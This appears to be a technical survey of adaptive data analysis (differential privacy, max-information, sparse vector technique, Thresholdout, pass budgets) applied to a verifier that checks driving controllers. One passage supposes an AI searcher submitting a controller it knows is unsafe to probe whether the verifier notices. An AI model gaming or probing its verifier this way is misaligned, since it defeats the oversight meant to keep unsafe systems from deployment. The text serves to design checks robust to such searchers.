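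The remaining step is to show that this average is close to the population mean. By Bayes' rule, a transcript from a purely private mechanism can make any value of a single record at most e<sup>ε</sup> times as probable as before. The average of a function between 0 and 1 can therefore shift by at most e<sup>ε</sup> − 1. Approximate privacy adds the terms with *d*. With this proof, the guarantee improves on the simple method of giving each question its own part of the data, and does so at much smaller sample sizes than earlier proofs required, even after other researchers had numerically optimised the constants in those proofs.

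### Counting transcripts

Like differential privacy, short answers limit what an analyst learns. They leave few possible transcripts, so the union bound that was too weak for exact scores gives a useful guarantee without any noise. Dwork and colleagues give a short proof of this description-length bound.

Suppose the analyst can see at most *N* different transcripts before asking the final question. For each possible transcript *y*, let *R*(*y*) be the set of datasets on which the question asked after *y* would get a badly wrong answer. Once *y* is fixed, so is the question, so ordinary statistics applies. Say a random dataset falls in *R*(*y*) with probability at most β. In the real interaction the transcript depends on the dataset, but a failure still means that the dataset is in *R*(*y*) for one of the *N* transcripts. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities:

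Pr(failure) ≤ *N*β

If the analyst tosses coins, the argument applies to each outcome of the tosses.

Suppose a mechanism gives only yes-or-no answers about a holdout set of 10,000 records. After 40 questions, there are at most 2<sup>40</sup>, or about a trillion, possible transcripts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sample mean for a fixed question differs from the population mean by more than five percentage points is at most 4 in 10<sup>22</sup>. For a question chosen after seeing the 40 answers, this bound is multiplied by the number of possible transcripts, which gives about 4 in ten billion. Each further answer doubles the bound, and after 72 answers it exceeds 1 and is useless.

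The length of an answer does not determine how much it reveals about any one record. The exact answer to "Is the label of record 17 a 1?" is only one bit, but it fully reveals that record's label, which differential privacy with a small ε does not allow. An answer with Laplace noise can have any number of decimal places and still reveal very little about any record.

### Max-information

Dwork and colleagues use a quantity called max-information to cover both approaches. It measures how much an output can change the probability of any particular dataset. If *Y* is the output and *S* the dataset, their max-information is the smallest number *k*, in bits, such that for every possible dataset *s* and output *y*,

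Pr(*S* = *s*, given *Y* = *y*) ≤ 2<sup>*k*</sup> × Pr(*S* = *s*)

Approximate max-information allows exceptions with a small total probability β. Suppose a failure has probability *p* when the question is independent of the data. If the analyst chooses the question after seeing an output with *k* bits of approximate max-information, the failure has probability at most 2<sup>*k*</sup>*p* + β.

An algorithm with *N* possible outputs has approximate max-information of at most log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/β). For a purely private algorithm, a simple limit is 1.44ε*n* bits, because replacing all *n* records one at a time changes the probability of an output by at most e<sup>ε*n*</sup>. If the records are independent, their effects largely cancel, and the limit falls to

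1.44 × ( ε²*n*/2 + ε√(*n* ln(2/β)/2) )

For the Laplace answer about 10,000 records at ε = 0.01, the simple limit is 144 bits. If the records are independent and β is one in a million, the limit is 4.6 bits. A failure with a probability of one in a million could then rise to a probability of at most about 25 in a million.

Max-information also covers significance tests, which the transfer theorem does not. A p-value can change greatly when one record changes, so it isn't a low-sensitivity query. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) shows how to correct for choosing a test after looking at the data. The corrected significance level is the usual level minus β, with the result divided by 2<sup>*k*</sup>. A researcher who chose a test after seeing that one Laplace answer would need a p-value below about 0.002 instead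 of 0.05.

Bits of max-information add up when an analyst uses several algorithms in a row, so short answers and purely private ones can be mixed in any order. Rogers and colleagues extend the max-information limit to approximate privacy, but only for independent records, and an earlier answer can destroy that independence. For instance, if an analyst learns only that the number of 1s in the dataset is even, each label depends on all the others. Rogers and colleagues construct a short-answer algorithm and an approximately private one that reveal the entire dataset when run in that order. If the approximately private one runs first, the limit still holds.

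### What the guarantees assume

The transfer theorem requires *n* records drawn independently from the distribution the analyst wants to know about. If the records come from a driving simulator, the theorem covers only the simulator, not real roads. The description-length bound doesn't require independent records, but it does require that each fixed question would probably get a good answer, and analysts usually rely on independence to show this.

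Queries must also have low sensitivity. An average of values between 0 and 1 qualifies. An average stopping distance also qualifies if the carmaker caps each distance, say at 100 metres, which gives a sensitivity of 100/*n* metres. The longest stop in the sample does not qualify, because one record can change it by up to 100 metres however many records there are. This limitation matters because safety checks are often about the worst case. The description-length bound can still cover a yes-or-no answer about the longest stop.

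Finally, the analyst must have no access to the holdout data except through the private answers, because post-processing covers only what someone computes from those answers. If a colleague publishes exact scores on the same holdout set, or an error message prints one of its records, the analyst's next question can depend on information that the privacy accounting doesn't include. The analyst can still freely study an independent training set and know exactly how the mechanism works, as long as the holdout records and the mechanism's random draws stay hidden.

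## How many questions a fixed sample can answer

The transfer theorem limits the error of a noisy answer to roughly σ, the standard deviation of the noise, plus ε, the total privacy loss. For *k* answers about *n* records, the Gaussian mechanism's total loss is roughly √*k*/(*n*σ), leaving out constants and logarithms. To keep σ and ε both near a tolerance τ, the engineer sets σ to about τ and then needs √*k*/(*n*τ) to be no larger than τ. This gives

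*n* ≈ √*k*/τ²

Sample splitting needs about 1/τ² new records for every question, or *k*/τ² for *k* questions. Bassily and colleagues proved that adding noise to the answers reduces the total to about √*k*/τ². For 10,000 adaptive questions and a tolerance of five percentage points, splitting requires 4 million records and noise requires 40,000. The first analysis of the noisy method, by Dwork and colleagues, had required √*k*/τ<sup>2.5</sup>, which is about four and a half times as much data at this tolerance.

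If one sample is reused to answer *k* questions with exact averages, its size must also grow in proportion to *k*. Keeping the majority-vote attack below five points after 10,000 random labelings takes about 400,000 records.

With noisy answers, a sample of size *n* can answer roughly *k* ≈ *n*²τ⁴ questions to within an error of τ. Theorists usually hold τ fixed and describe this as *n*² questions, which can mislead. For a sample of 40,000, *n*² is 1.6 billion, but at an error of five percentage points (τ = 0.05), the factor τ⁴ reduces that to 10,000.

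### What the constants do to these figures

Restoring the constants and logarithms changes the comparison. The table gives the number of records needed to answer 10,000 questions to within five points with 95 percent confidence. The first two rows use Hoeffding's inequality, and the third uses the transfer theorem of Jung and colleagues.

| Method | Growth | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, all questions fixed in advance | (log *k*)/τ² | 2,600 |
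| New records for every question | *k*/τ² | 26 million |
| One sample with Gaussian noise | √*k*/τ² | 3.8 million |

Noise still needs less data than splitting, but now one-seventh as much instead of one-hundredth. The two methods need the same amount of data at around 300 questions. For a hundred questions, splitting needs half as many records as noise.

Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, compared several published bounds with sample splitting and found that the bounds improved on it only when the dataset and the number of rounds were both large. Better proofs would not help much for Gaussian noise. They tightened the bound for that case as far as they could, then attacked the mechanism with the most damaging final question they could derive. With 5,000 records and up to 50,000 questions, the attack's typical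 error was within a factor of 2.5 of the bound.

Most analysts are not trying to overfit, however, and Rogers and colleagues designed a procedure called Guess and Check to take advantage of this. The engineer divides the records into two parts. Any method, even one with no guarantee, can be used on the first part to produce a proposed answer and a margin of error. The procedure then compares the proposed answer with the average on the second part. If the two are close enough, the analyst receives the proposed answer unchanged and learns nothing about the second part except that the check succeeded. Otherwise, the analyst receives a rounded average from the second part, and later checks become stricter.

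The guarantee comes from counting transcripts. If five of 10,000 checks fail and the procedure rounds those five answers to whole percentage points, there are about 10<sup>28</sup> possible transcripts, as many as for 93 yes-or-no answers. In simulated analyses, the resulting confidence intervals improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude and beat sample splitting even at modest sample sizes. The intervals are valid even for a hostile analyst, but an analyst who overfits will fail many checks, and the procedure will eventually stop answering.

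### Why efficient mechanisms stop near *n*² questions

Adding noise more cleverly will not, in general, get far beyond *n*² questions. Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved the first such limit, at about *n*³ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered it to about *n*², which matches what noise can achieve. Both results apply to efficient mechanisms, whose running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the records. They also assume, as nearly all encryption does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

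The proofs use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers invented to trace pirated films. A distributor puts a different pattern of watermarks in each customer's copy, so that even if several customers mix their copies, the pirated version points back to them. In the attack on a mechanism, the sampled records are the pirates and the mechanism's answers are the pirated film. In outline:

1. The analyst creates a population of 2,000*n* equally likely records. Each consists of an identity number and a secret encryption key. The mechanism receives *n* of them at random.
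2. For each question, the analyst randomly gives every record a value of +1 or −1 and asks for the population average. The proportion of +1s varies from question to question. The analyst encrypts each value with that record's key, so the mechanism can read the values only for records in its sample.
3. The analyst keeps a score for every record in the population. It rises when the record's value has the same sign as the mechanism's answer and falls when the signs differ.
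4. When a record's score passes a threshold, the analyst concludes that it is in the sample and sets its value to zero in all later questions.

An accurate mechanism has to base its answers on the sample, so its answers agree with the sampled values slightly more often than chance. That agreement is spread over *n* records, so each record's score rises by about 1/*n* per question. After *k* questions, the score has risen by about *k*/*n*, and random variation has shifted it by about √*k*. The rise exceeds the random variation once *k* exceeds about *n*². By then the analyst has identified and blanked out essentially the whole sample, so the mechanism has nothing left to base an accurate answer on.

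Hardt and Ullman's attack recovered one record at a time, using about *n*² questions for each, or about *n*³ in total. The later attack builds up all the scores at the same time. It uses only the sign of each answer and succeeds even if nearly half the answers are wrong, so giving coarser answers doesn't prevent it.

Slow mechanisms can answer more questions when records are small. One known method keeps a weight for every possible record, which means about a billion weights for thirty yes-or-no attributes and too many to compute with for a hundred. For *d* such attributes, it needs a sample of about √*d* (log *k*)/τ³ to answer *k* questions, so the number of questions can grow exponentially with the sample size. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) gives a lower bound with the same 1/τ³ factor. Steinke and Ullman show, without any cryptographic assumption, that if records have around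 *n*² attributes, even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails after about *n*² questions.

### How far the limit applies to an AI searcher

In these proofs, the analyst designs the population and keeps all its keys. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who fully knows the distribution would have little reason to ask a mechanism about it. They define a "balanced" adversary with two parts that can't communicate. One chooses the distribution and supplies the sample, while the other asks the questions and starts with no private knowledge.

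The limit of about *n*² still holds after this change, but the proof needs public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message and only the key's owner can read it. The analyst first asks for the public key one bit at a time, then uses it to encrypt the later questions. Nissim and colleagues also prove that no balanced attack structured like all the known ones can defeat a mechanism with unlimited computing power. A slow mechanism might therefore answer many more questions from a balanced analyst, though nobody has shown that one can.

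Their objection is persuasive for a scientist, who asks because the answer is unknown, but less so for an AI system searching for a controller that the verifier will approve. The system may submit a controller it has already identified as unsafe, only to test whether the verifier notices. Having the true answers would then be an advantage, because any disagreement with them reveals a mistake by the verifier.

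The encryption stops the mechanism from examining a question's values outside the sample, but many simple mechanisms never do that. Hardt and Ullman call a mechanism "natural" if it uses only the question's values on the sampled records, as a noisy average does. The attack works against natural mechanisms without encryption, even if everyone knows the distribution. A verifier is natural if it runs each controller on a fixed set of stored scenarios and reports a noisy success rate.

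The assumption that the searcher can ask any question is more doubtful, because the attack requires controllers that succeed and fail on different scenarios in a random pattern. A large neural network that recognises individual scenarios could behave that way, but a controller with three adjustable settings could not. The proofs also show only that some searcher can defeat every efficient mechanism, and ordinary optimisation may be far less effective than that searcher.

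### Random subsamples instead of noise

A mechanism can get its randomness from the choice of records. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) considers questions that are each answered from *w* randomly chosen records and have only a small number *r* of possible answers. A sample of order *w*√(*kr*) is enough to keep the answers to *k* adaptive questions representative of the population.

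This leads to a simple way of estimating averages. For each question, the mechanism draws a few hundred records at random and generates a 0 or 1 for each, with the question's value on that record as the probability of a 1. It then reports the fraction of 1s. The required sample size again grows roughly as √*k*/τ². In the example with 40,000 records and 10,000 questions, each answer would use about 400 records, so a given record has about a 1 percent chance of affecting it. By Blanc's bound, all four million 0s and 1s together reveal at most about 580 bits of information about the sample. The method does not satisfy differential privacy with useful parameters, so the proof limits this total information directly.

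Safety checks often concern rare failures, and for these the subsampling guarantee is tighter. The error shrinks with the standard deviation of the votes, which is five times smaller at a true rate of 1 percent than at 50 percent. A sample that gives a tolerance of five percentage points at a true rate near 50 percent gives about one point at 1 percent. A verifier with a large store of scenarios could use this method with little computation, running each controller on only a few hundred of them.

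The random draws have to stay private. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst with unlimited computing power can defeat any deterministic mechanism, such as one that only rounds, after about *n* questions. The analyst works out what the mechanism would answer for every dataset that is still possible, then picks a question for which those answers differ. Each answer rules out a fixed fraction of the remaining datasets. (The researchers credit ChatGPT with the proof of the general case.) If the mechanism has *b* private random bits, the limit rises only to about *n* + *b*, so answering *n*² questions takes about *n*² random bits.

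Cohen and colleagues confirm that a deterministic mechanism can still answer about *n*² questions when the searcher has limited computing power, as real searchers do. The mechanism extracts a few random bits from the sample and stretches them with a pseudorandom generator, a standard cryptographic tool.

### Correlated records, known distributions and several criteria

All these rates assume independent records. A carmaker's 40,000 emergency stops might come from only 200 journeys, each with the same driver, tyres and weather throughout. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) allows such correlations but restricts the analyst to "concentrated" questions, for which the average on a new sample would probably be close to the true average. Even when these averages are as reliable as they would be for independent records, a mechanism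 that adds noise to them can answer only about *n* questions, compared with *n*² in the independent case. A matching mechanism achieves this limit.

In Rapoport and colleagues' hard case, the sample contains a few distinct records, each repeated many times. For example, a sample of 40,000 could contain 200 distinct records, each repeated 200 times. A question about one small group of possible records barely changes the overall average, so it counts as concentrated, but its answer can still help identify a repeated record. They prove that adding noise of any size fails in this case.

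Prior knowledge of the distribution can make the problem much easier. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, assumes that the mechanism can draw records from a known reference distribution, and that no record is more than 1/λ times as likely under the real distribution as under the reference. The amount of data an efficient mechanism needs then grows only with log *k*. For example, engineers may know how a simulator generates road scenarios but not which ones make a particular car skid. If the reference distribution labels each scenario "skid" or "no skid" by a fair coin flip, a real record is at most twice as likely as it is under the reference, so λ is 1/2.

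The mechanism answers from a sketch of the data, a weighted list of earlier questions that starts out empty. It estimates each answer by comparing the new question with the stored ones on random draws from the reference distribution. It then checks the estimate against the sample and corrects the sketch by adding the new question only if the two differ by more than a threshold. The number of corrections stays below about 1/(λτ²) however many questions the analyst asks, so there are few enough possible transcripts for a union bound. The hardness results don't apply because their populations contain secret keys, which make the real records extremely unlikely under any reference distribution the mechanism could know. However, Huh's guarantee requires a sample that grows as 1/τ⁴, which is 160,000 at five percentage points before any other factor, so the method is worth using only for very long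 series of questions.

A mechanism can also need less data by revealing less. A leaderboard that reports only the best score so far, on a single criterion, needs a sample size of order log *k*. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards with several criteria that users can weight as they like. The required sample size still grows logarithmically for any fixed number of criteria, but growth returns to √*k* once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*. With that many criteria, nearly every submission can be the best under some weighting, so nearly every one produces an informative answer.

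Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. When the feedback included the individual task scores of every submission that no earlier submission had matched or beaten on every task, the attacker ranked first on the reused test questions but not on the held-out questions in an average of 95 percent of trials. When the feedback included only new records in the overall score, this happened in 49 percent of trials. A verifier that reports separately on each rule of a driving rulebook gives the more detailed kind of feedback.

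### Counting rounds instead of questions

An analyst can ask 10,000 questions in very few rounds if most of them do not depend on earlier answers. In *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) describe AdaptFun, a tool that estimates the number of rounds from an analysis program's source code. It traces which answers can influence which later questions, accounts for how many times each loop can run, and finds an upper limit on the longest chain of dependent questions.

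The engineer can choose a mechanism based on how the questions depend on earlier answers. In one test, 400 questions fixed in advance led to a single final question, and sample splitting gave the smallest error. In another, each of 400 questions depended on the answers before it, and Gaussian noise reduced the error.

AdaptFun needs a program whose dependencies it can trace, so it doesn't help much with a large neural network that reads every answer before making its next proposal. The engineer can still limit the rounds by accepting proposals only in batches. For 10,000 questions in ten batches of 1,000, with a new sample for each batch, 26,000 records in total would keep every answer within five points. That is less than a hundredth of what Gaussian noise needs when every question is adaptive, but the searcher has to choose all the proposals in a batch before seeing any of that batch's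 results.

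## Pass-fail checks that charge only for rare answers

An engineer looking for one good classifier among thousands can ask whether each one scores above 60 percent, without needing an accurate score for every bad one. Nearly every answer will be no. Several mechanisms deduct from the analyst's budget only when the rare answer occurs, so a budget of ten yes answers can last for a very long series of questions. A verifier could work the same way if most proposals fail, with only "pass" answers using up the budget.

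### AboveThreshold and the sparse vector technique

The simplest of these mechanisms, AboveThreshold, takes a threshold and a series of queries, each with sensitivity at most Δ. The analyst can choose each query after seeing the earlier answers. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Add Laplace noise with *b* = 2Δ/ε to the threshold, and keep the result secret.
2. For each query, compute the exact answer and add new Laplace noise with *b* = 4Δ/ε.
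3. If the noisy answer is under the noisy threshold, report "below" and go on to the next query.
4. Otherwise, report "above" and stop.

The total privacy loss is ε, however many queries come before the "above".

With 10,000 holdout records and ε = 0.1, the noise scale *b* is 0.2 percentage points for the threshold and 0.4 points for each query. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and the noise moves it to 60.15. A classifier with an exact score of 58.30 percent and a noise draw of +0.52 gets a noisy score of 58.82, so the answer is "below". If the engineer instead published a thousand scores with the same 0.4-point noise, each would have a privacy loss of ε = 0.025, and the total under advanced composition would be about 4.8.

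The majority-vote attack fails against this mechanism. A random labeling scores close to 50 percent, so with a threshold of 60 percent the analyst gets the answer "below" a thousand times and can't tell which labelings to reverse. With a threshold of 50 percent, about half the answers would be "above", and the mechanism would stop after a query or two.

The *sparse vector technique* extends AboveThreshold to *c* "above" answers. In the version from *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016), the engineer divides the privacy budget into ε<sub>1</sub> for the threshold and ε<sub>2</sub> for the queries. The noise on the threshold has *b* = Δ/ε<sub>1</sub>, and the noise on each query has *b* = 2*c*Δ/ε<sub>2</sub>. The total privacy loss is ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub>. The technique dates from 2009 and is still used. For example, *On Differentially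 Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) uses a version in which every query can have its own threshold.

Each additional "above" answer the engineer allows makes all the answers noisier. With 10,000 records and a budget of ε = 0.1 split equally, allowing ten "above" answers instead of one raises *b* for each query from 0.4 to 4 points. Lyu and colleagues show that the comparison is most accurate when ε<sub>1</sub> and ε<sub>2</sub> are in the ratio 1 to (2*c*)<sup>2/3</sup>. For ten answers, that ratio reduces the standard deviation of the combined noise from 5.7 points to 3.4.

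The technique loses its advantage if "above" answers are common. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) examines one version on data with far more variables than records. In one case, that version's privacy bound allows an ε of about 450, which is practically no protection.

"Below" answers also reduce accuracy indirectly, because every query is another chance for an extreme noise draw to produce the wrong answer. By a standard bound, AboveThreshold with these 10,000 records and ε = 0.1 needs scores at least 8.5 points from the threshold to answer a thousand queries correctly with 95 percent probability. For a million queries, the gap must be at least 14 points.

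### Why "below" answers cost so little privacy

Suppose a thousand queries in a row return "below" on a dataset *S*. On a neighbouring dataset *S*′, every query's value may be higher by Δ, which makes each "below" slightly less likely. If the comparisons were independent, these small changes could multiply into a large one.

But all the queries share one noisy threshold. If the threshold were also higher by Δ, every query would be at least as likely to fall below it on *S*′ as it was on *S*. Let *z* be the noise on the threshold and *f*<sub>S</sub>(*z*) the probability that all the answers are "below" for that *z*. Then

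*f*<sub>S</sub>(*z*) ≤ *f*<sub>S′</sub>(*z* + Δ)

The Laplace curve on the threshold is at most e<sup>ε<sub>1</sub></sup> times as high at *z* as at *z* + Δ. Combining the two inequalities and adding up over all values of *z* gives

Pr(all "below" on *S*) ≤ e<sup>ε<sub>1</sub></sup> × Pr(all "below" on *S*′)

The number of queries appears nowhere in this bound. One shift of the threshold covers them all.

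Raising the threshold makes an "above" answer harder to get. The query's value may also be Δ lower on *S*′, so its noise has to be 2Δ higher to produce the same answer. With *b* = 2*c*Δ/ε<sub>2</sub>, each "above" answer uses ε<sub>2</sub>/*c* of the privacy budget, and all *c* of them use ε<sub>2</sub>. Lowering the threshold in the proof instead would let the "above" answers use none of the budget, but the proof can't shift the threshold both ways at once.

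### Faulty published versions

Several researchers got this argument wrong. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions of the technique, including their own, and found that four were not as private as claimed.

| Where the version appeared | What was wrong | Actual privacy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture notes, 2011 | It reported the noisy value of each query above the threshold | No finite limit |
| Search for frequent combinations of items, 2014 | The query noise did not grow with *c* | (1 + 6*c*)/4 times the claimed ε |
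| Choice of variables for a classifier, 2014 | It had no query noise and no limit on "above" answers | No finite limit |
| Publication of high-dimensional data, 2015 | It had no limit on "above" answers | No finite limit |

The easiest mistake to make is the one in the lecture-notes version, which reports the noisy value of a query that passes. If the analyst learns that this value is 61.2, they also learn that the noisy threshold is no higher than 61.2. The "below" answers use up privacy budget unless the threshold noise stays secret. An engineer who wants to report a value can safely compute it again with separate noise and count that release against the privacy budget.

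Without query noise, the answers can rule out a dataset. For example, two queries have the values 0 and 1 on *S*, and 1 and 0 on *S*′, and the threshold is 0 before noise. The answers "below, above" can occur on *S*, when the noisy threshold falls between 0 and 1. On *S*′ they would require a noisy threshold both above 1 and no higher than 0, which is impossible, so anyone who sees them can rule out *S*′.

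Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, correctly concluded that versions without a limit on "above" answers are not private for any finite ε, but their proof contained an error. Lyu and colleagues found it when they noticed that the same reasoning would also imply that a correct version is not private. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) calls the technique's privacy proof "notoriously tricky" to write by hand and presents a tool that checks it by machine, with a few annotations from the programmer. A verifier that relies on this technique would be safer using a version that has passed such a check.

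### Charging for any private test

*The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Analysis across Interactive Computations* (Cohen and Lyu, 2023) gives another way, besides a noisy threshold, to keep common answers from using much of the privacy budget. It shows that an engineer can run any sequence of ε-differentially private yes-or-no tests, publish every result, and count only the yes answers against the budget. Each yes uses about as much of the budget as two tests.

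The proof treats the result of a private test on two neighbouring datasets as a two-stage random draw. With some probability *p*, the result comes from a distribution that is the same for both datasets, so it reveals nothing about which one is in use. Otherwise it comes from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and the probability of a yes is then at least 1/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1), which is nearly one half when ε is small. The number of revealing tests can therefore be estimated from the number of yes answers, at about two revealing tests per yes.

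Either answer can be the one that uses privacy budget. *Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) uses this method for its simplicity and points out that "above" and "below" are interchangeable in it. The method's weakness is that the count is reliable only after enough yes answers, at least on the order of ln(1/δ), which is about 14 when δ is one in a million. A verifier that stops at its first pass would still need the privacy budget for roughly that many, so the noisy threshold suits it better.

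### Thresholdout

Thresholdout applies the sparse vector technique to a holdout set. The analyst has full access to a training set and uses the holdout set only to find out whether a result from the training set is real. In pseudocode, with Lap(*b*) for a new draw of Laplace noise, the mechanism is:

```
threshold = T + Lap(2σ)
for each query q:
    if B < 1: stop
    gap = |holdout mean of q - training mean of q|
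    if gap > threshold + Lap(4σ):
        B = B - 1
        threshold = T + Lap(2σ)
        answer with holdout mean of q + Lap(σ)
    else:
        answer with training mean of q
```

When the two means are close, the analyst gets the training mean, which they already had, and learns only that the holdout mean is close to it. When they are far apart, the analyst gets a noisy holdout mean and the budget *B* goes down by one. This value has its own noise, so Thresholdout avoids the error in the 2011 lecture notes. The privacy loss over the whole series is at most 2*B*/(σ*n*).

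The main theorem by Dwork and colleagues covers up to *m* adaptive queries, with *T* = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96 ln(4*m*/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the population mean until *B* queries have had training means that were wrong by more than τ/2. The holdout set has to be of order

(ln(*m*/β)/τ²) × min( *B*, √(*B* ln(ln(*m*/β)/τ)) )

The first factor is the sample size needed for *m* questions fixed in advance. The analyst can therefore ask a number of questions that grows exponentially with *n*, as long as somewhat fewer than *n*² of them overfit.

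The theorem's constants are large. For a thousand queries, ten of which may overfit, with a tolerance of five points and 95 percent confidence, the theorem as stated requires about 69 million holdout records for Thresholdout. Using new records for each query would require only 2.1 million. For a million queries, however, Thresholdout requires 112 million records, while using new records for each query would require 3.5 billion.

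### The experiment with random labels

When Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout, they set *T* to 0.04 and the noise parameter to 0.01, and replaced the Laplace noise with normal noise. These were not the theorem's settings.

In the first experiment, the training and holdout sets each had *n* = 10,000 records, with *d* = 10,000 normally distributed variables and a label chosen by coin flip. No classifier could truly be right more than 50 percent of the time. The simulated analyst worked in a conventional way:

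1. Measure each variable's correlation with the label on both sets.
2. Keep a variable if the two correlations have the same sign and both are at least 1/√*n*, or one standard deviation.
3. Choose the *k* remaining variables with the largest correlations on the training set.
4. Add these variables together, reversing those with a negative correlation, and predict the label from the sign of the sum.

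For *k* = 500, accuracy was over 63 percent on the ordinary holdout set and about the same on the training set, so comparing the two would not have warned the analyst.

A short calculation reproduces the result. By chance, about 32 percent of useless variables have a correlation of at least one standard deviation, in either direction, on the training set. Of those, 16 percent also do so on the holdout set with the same sign, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. Their holdout correlations average about 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.015 each. The sum of 500 such variables is shifted towards the correct label by 7.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 22.4, so it gives the right answer 63 percent of the time.

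With Thresholdout, the classifier's accuracy on the holdout set stayed close to its accuracy on new data. A useless variable's correlations in the training and holdout sets rarely differ by as much as 0.04, so for most variables the analyst learned nothing about the holdout set's chance patterns. The reported accuracy could still be wrong by up to four percentage points, because Thresholdout returns the training accuracy when the gap between training and holdout accuracy is that small.

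The second experiment tested whether Thresholdout could still find real signal, since a mechanism that rejected everything would also have prevented overfitting. Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables informative by shifting each one's mean by 0.06 towards the label. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier. The best possible accuracy from those 20 variables is about 61 percent, by the calculation used above. Adding 480 useless variables to them would lower the true accuracy to about 52 percent, even though the score on the ordinary holdout set would rise.

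These two simulations show that the mechanism can work with far less data than the theorem requires, but they used only one kind of analyst, and their settings come with no guarantee.

### SparseValidate

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which adds no noise. The analyst can submit any yes-or-no function of the entire holdout set and receives the exact one-bit answer. The engineer sets two limits, *m* on the total number of questions and *B* on the number of answers equal to 1. The mechanism stops when either limit is reached.

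The guarantee comes from the description-length bound. Most answers must be 0, so at most *m*<sup>*B*</sup> different histories can come before any question, which is far fewer than 2<sup>*m*</sup> when *B* is small. Therefore, if a question would return 1 with probability at most β on a new holdout set, it returns 1 with probability at most *m*<sup>*B*</sup>β in the actual series.

A question can also be about the worst case, such as "Does this controller hit anything in any stored scenario?" In the original design, a 1 means a result has failed validation, so the analyst can run many checks, and only overfitted results count toward the limit. A safety verifier can use the same method with 1 meaning "pass".

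### A pass budget for a safety check

Suppose a verifier tests every controller on the same *n* = 5,000 random driving scenarios. A controller is bad if its true failure rate, over everything the scenario generator could produce, is above some limit. The verifier passes a controller only if its failure rate on the 5,000 scenarios is at least five percentage points below the limit. For a controller chosen without sight of the scenarios, Hoeffding's inequality gives the chance that a bad one passes:

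exp(−2 × 5,000 × 0.05²) = e<sup>−25</sup> ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup>

Now a searcher submits up to 1,000 controllers, choosing each one after learning whether the last one passed. The first controller can't depend on the scenarios. If it fails, the second is whatever the searcher would submit after one failure, which is also settled before testing begins. The same is true of the third controller after two failures, and so on. So until the first pass, the searcher is submitting controllers in order from a list it could have written in advance.

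A verifier that stops at the first controller to pass therefore tests a fixed list, so the union bound applies. The chance that a bad controller passes is at most 1,000 × e<sup>−25</sup>, or about 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. A more intelligent searcher can't raise the chance above this bound, because it holds for every possible list.

If the verifier continues after the first pass, the searcher learns which controller passed, and its next controller can depend on that. A *pass budget* is the number of "pass" answers the verifier will give before it stops answering. The positions of the first *j* passes in the series determine the whole history up to the *j*th pass, including which controller receives it. There are C(1,000, *j*) ways to choose *j* positions out of 1,000, and each one picks out a single controller fixed in advance. To bound the risk for a budget of *B*, the union bound therefore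 has to cover C(1,000, 1) + … + C(1,000, *B*) controllers.

| Pass budget | Controllers to cover | Chance that any bad one passes, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 2 | 500,500 | 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 167 million | 0.002 |
| 4 | 42 billion | 0.6 |

With a fifth pass, the bound is above 100, so it guarantees nothing. The printed theorem for SparseValidate is looser than this count because it includes histories in which the budget has already run out. For a budget of one, it gives about 7 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, which is 500 times too high.

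At this margin, the engineer can keep the same bound by adding at most about 1,400 scenarios for each further pass. With 145,000 scenarios, the engineer could drop the pass budget, because multiplying the new chance for a fixed controller by all 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible transcripts gives only about 10<sup>−14</sup>.

Changing the scenarios after each pass also extends the budget, because the searcher then starts a new fixed list against scenarios it has learned nothing about. Twenty passes would take 100,000 scenarios, and the total risk would be at most twenty times that of a single pass, or about 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Using new scenarios for every controller would take 5 million. Dwork and colleagues apply the same principle in their work on statistical validity, where one method draws on its budget for a round of adaptive questions only if that round causes overfitting.

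A five-point margin is far too coarse for a serious hazard. If the carmaker wants to reject any controller that fails in more than one scenario in a thousand, the verifier can require zero failures in 25,000 scenarios. A controller just over the limit passes that test with probability 0.999<sup>25,000</sup>, which is again about e<sup>−25</sup>, so the table still applies. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose when failures are rare. With a limit of 10 percent and a pass mark of 5 percent on the original 5,000 scenarios, a sharper bound on the probability that a fixed bad controller passes is about e<sup>−84</sup>. That would keep the total risk below 0.0004 even with fifteen passes.

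All these figures assume that the searcher receives only "pass" or "fail". If the verifier also reports how many scenarios a controller failed, or takes noticeably longer to reject a near miss, there are many more possible histories and the count is wrong. The figures also don't account for errors in the scenario generator, such as leaving out slippery stripes, which no number of its scenarios would reveal.

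### When passes are common

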